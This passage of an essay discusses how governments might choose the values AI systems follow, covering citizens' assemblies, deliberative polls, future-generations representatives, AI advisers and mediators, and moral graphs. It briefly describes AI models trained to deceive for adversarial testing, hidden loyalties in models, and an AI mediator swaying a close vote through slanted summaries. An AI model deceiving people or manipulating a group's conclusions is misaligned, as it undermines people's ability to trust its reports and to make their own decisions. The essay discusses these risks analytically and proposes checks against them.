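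At the end, 87% of members voted against keeping the ban as it stood, and 64% wanted the law to allow abortion for any reason, most of them with a time limit. A parliamentary committee studied the recommendations, the government called a referendum, and 66% of voters supported repeal in May 2018. The Assembly had a large effect on policy, though it probably changed politicians' minds more than voters'. In an exit poll, about three-quarters of voters said they had always known how they would vote. The members' final votes also don't show how many of them had changed their minds.

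Other Irish assemblies have had less success. In March 2024, voters heavily rejected two amendments on family and care that followed from one assembly's work, although the government had changed the proposed wording.

Deliberative polls measure changes of opinion directly. James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford University, developed the method. A random sample of people answers a questionnaire, discusses balanced briefing papers in small groups, questions experts and then answers the questionnaire again. For "America in One Room", Fishkin and his colleagues brought 523 registered voters to Texas for a long weekend in September 2019. A control group answered the same questions at home.

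Some opinions changed a great deal. Republican support for requiring unauthorised immigrants to return home before applying to live in the United States fell from 79% to 40%, and Democratic support for giving every newborn a government savings bond fell from 62% to 21%. But no official body had commissioned the event or had to respond to it, and it led to no law. Earlier polls in Texas had more influence because electricity companies ran them to help plan their investments. The share of customers willing to pay more for renewable energy rose from 52% to 84%, and the state later became the country's largest producer of wind power.

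Assemblies and deliberative polls do well on information and breadth. Members have no career in government to protect, so they can contradict a leader more safely than a minister can. However, the government usually picks the question and can ignore the answer. Small assemblies can also misrepresent the public by chance. If 55% of the public would support a clause after deliberation, a random assembly of 99 would have about a 16% chance of voting against it, compared with 1% for a group of 523. An assembly deciding something permanent should therefore need more than a bare majority.

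Companies have already used public deliberation on how AI should behave. In 2023, Meta and Stanford held a deliberative poll of about 1,500 people in four countries on how chatbots should behave. The same year, Anthropic and a non-profit group asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, then trained a small model on the result. These trials come closest to a public choice of AI values. The companies risked little by running them, because they kept the final say.

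### Speaking for later generations

A choice of long-run values most affects people who haven't been born, so some researchers have asked volunteers to represent them. Japanese economists call this approach Future Design. In the first experiment, at Kochi University of Technology in 2014, groups of three students had ten minutes to choose between 3,600 yen and 2,700 yen. If they took the larger sum, both options shrank by 900 yen for the next group. Four groups in a row would get 9,000 yen in total if they all took the larger sum, and 10,800 yen if they all took the smaller one.

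Without a representative, 28% of groups took the smaller, sustainable sum. When one member had instructions to speak for later groups, 60% of groups did. The representative's pay still came from the group's money, so arguing for the smaller sum could reduce it. About 30% of representatives still favoured the selfish option, but 54% of the other members in their groups supported the sustainable one, compared with 28% of people in groups without a representative. The effect was largest in groups where few members were generous to begin with.

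The experiment was small. Its 60 group decisions came from only 12 chains of groups, and each group could see what earlier groups in its chain had chosen. Later experiments have found similar effects with other methods. In *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations* (2021), Shahen, Kotani and Saijo had individuals imagine themselves in the next generation before deciding for their own. By one later account, this made them 15.8% more likely to choose the sustainable option.

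Kuo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of imaginary future generations on the preference for carbon tax*, tested a similar exercise in an online survey in Taiwan in 2021. Half the respondents answered five open questions about future generations and took on their role. This raised the probability of choosing a carbon tax over the existing policy by 11%, though nobody had to pay the tax. Kuo and colleagues also report that the method had little effect on city dwellers in Bangladesh and didn't increase donations to environmental groups elsewhere.

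Another obstacle, identified in an earlier study, is that people hesitate to make a sacrifice if they fear that the next generation will waste it. An expiry clause could make this worse, because a government may put less effort into a specification that its successor can discard.

A representative of future generations would find it much harder to speak for their values than for their material needs. People in 2100 will almost certainly want clean water, but what they value may depend on what the government chooses now. If it trains AI and educates children to admire obedience, later generations may be grateful, so their predicted approval would be poor evidence that the choice was right. The representative could still argue for leaving them able to choose, which doesn't require guessing what they will want.

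Some countries have appointed an official to represent future generations. In 2001 Israel's parliament created a Commission for Future Generations, led by Shlomo Shoham, a retired judge. He could demand information from ministries, comment on bills and ask for time to prepare his comments, which could delay a vote. Some legislators thought this gave him too much influence. Parliament appointed no successor when his term ended in 2006 and later abolished the post. Hungary created a strong commissioner in 2008 and reduced the office to a deputy's position four years later. Since 2016 Wales has had a commissioner who can review public bodies and make recommendations but can't block anything.

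Three cases are too few to be sure why one office survived, but legislators can easily remove an official who slows them down. A commissioner for AI values would need protection from dismissal, and a government in a hurry would have even more reason to dismiss the commissioner.

### AI advice on moral questions

Shulman thinks AI could greatly improve how societies reason, including about ethics. His argument in the 80,000 Hours interview has four main steps:

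1. Researchers find rules of reasoning that work well on questions with known answers. For example, some journals now accept studies before anyone knows the results, and he says these studies hold up much better than others.
2. They train AI systems to follow those rules.
3. They also train an AI to deceive people while obeying the rules, and improve the rules until its lies no longer succeed.
4. They apply the same rules to questions without agreed answers, such as those in philosophy.

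His argument makes it plausible that moral reflection would become quick and cheap, though he doesn't claim this himself. If a government studied 10,000 difficult cases under a draft specification, and each took an expert an hour, one person would need about five years. Ten thousand copies of an AI could finish in an hour. Legislators would still need about 17 hours to spend ten minutes on each of the 100 most important cases, so most of the remaining delay would come from people making up their minds.

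The last step is the least certain, because moral conclusions can't be checked against known correct answers. Shulman points out that many moral disputes have rested on false factual claims. For example, opponents of letting women into certain professions said that women didn't want to enter them, but a ban would have been unnecessary if that were true. Honest AI could help settle disputes like that, but it would help less when people agree on all the facts and still want different futures.

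Shulman also sees a serious danger. People who regard their religion or politics as beyond question might ask AI to protect their beliefs from challenge. A ruling party could use AI to maximise its officials' loyalty scores, and those officials, with their judgement badly distorted, might later choose values for the whole country. He still thinks AI will most likely improve public understanding.

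Karnofsky's warning against relying on "just ask the AI" applies even to honest systems. He noted that developers might, for safety, deliberately build narrow AI that could speed up science but couldn't advise on how to govern the world. He also thought an agreed picture of success would help governments and companies cooperate, and they would need that picture before AI advisers existed.

A government would also have to decide whose AI advises it. Shulman said in 2024 that researchers couldn't yet reliably detect a hidden loyalty in a model. He suggests that rival parties train or audit their own models. If models that opponents built separately gave the same answer, people would have good reason to trust it. A party with a weaker model could use it to cross-examine a stronger one, since checking an argument is often easier than finding it. A leader who allowed only one official AI adviser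 would lose these checks and might not notice the loss.

### AI as mediator and persuader

AI can also help people talk to one another. In 2024 a team at Google DeepMind published a study of the "Habermas Machine", an AI system named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Small groups of people in Britain wrote down their views on a political question, and the system drafted statements that it predicted the whole group would support. Members ranked the drafts and criticised the winner, and the system used their criticisms to revise it. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards.

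A legislature could use such a system to find wording that most factions accept and to run thousands of discussions at once. But the groups discussed ordinary political questions and had little to lose, and agreement alone doesn't show that anyone understood the issue better.

Since then, evidence has grown that AI can produce agreement by persuading people. Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026) that AI out-persuaded champion debaters and was almost three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for charity. In a 2025 study of nearly 77,000 people in Britain, Hackenburg and another team found that the methods that made AI more persuasive also tended to make it less accurate.

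A mediator wouldn't need much of this ability to decide a close vote. If 47 members of a 99-person assembly supported a clause, the mediator would have to persuade only three of the 52 opponents. It could do so through its choice of summaries, without stating anything false. A government could check for this by giving similar groups different mediators, including human ones, and comparing the groups' conclusions. If those conclusions depended mainly on the mediator, the government should not treat them as the groups' own.

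### Recording collective values

A government has to put whatever people conclude into a form that AI can follow. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) that the usual methods, lists of preferences and written principles, are inadequate. A list of preferences records what people chose but not why, so it can't separate a considered value from a habit or an addiction. Written principles leave too much open to interpretation. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, an instruction to be helpful could justify either giving them or refusing.

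"Full-Stack Alignment" proposes "thick models of value", which record values together with the reasons behind them and how they relate to one another. Its main example is the moral graph, from earlier work by several of the same researchers. An AI interviews participants about what they would pay attention to in a hard case, such as deciding how a chatbot should answer a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Someone who starts by quoting the Bible might end up caring that the girl can talk to mentors she trusts. Participants then judge whether a person who moved from one value to another would become wiser, and the graph combines those judgments.

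In a representative American sample, 89% considered the process and its output fair, even if their own value didn't win. This is encouraging, but it only measures acceptance, and the participants were advising a chatbot rather than binding their descendants. The method also involves moral choices. It filters out slogans such as "pro-life", which some people would say expresses exactly what they value. Whoever writes the interviewer's questions also has some of a mediator's power.

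Edelman and colleagues would eventually let AI representatives use such graphs to respond to events faster than voters could. For example, if a company's AI won permits for a project that would displace thousands of people, those people's AI representatives could negotiate limits immediately. This would help a government keep up with rapid change, but citizens would only find out afterwards whether the AI had extended their values correctly, so they would need a way to overrule the AI. The researchers describe thick models as still mostly theoretical.

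### What the hasty cabinet could do instead

The prime minister who gave a cabinet two weeks to approve a 60-page specification could combine several of these procedures. Parliament would first adopt a short list of prohibitions and let the AI do only limited work for two years. A citizens' assembly of several hundred would examine disputed cases, with one member in each discussion group speaking for later generations. Each party would bring its own AI adviser. Parliament would then need a two-thirds vote to adopt a fuller text, and a court would check it against the prohibitions.

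Each part has a precedent except the AI advisers and a reliable way to make the AI keep to the deadline. The government would depend most on those two parts if AI progress were very fast. Ireland took 18 months to go from the Assembly's first meeting on abortion to the referendum, and South Africa took about three years to complete its two stages. A government could shorten the process by holding the assembly and writing the prohibitions before the AI existed, but it couldn't test how the AI would apply them until later.

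The prime minister would also have to agree to this. A leader who might soon be in opposition is more likely to agree, as with the constitutional courts in South Korea and Taiwan. Parliament would therefore have its best chance of enacting these procedures while the next election is still uncertain and the AI can't yet replace the people who would enforce them.
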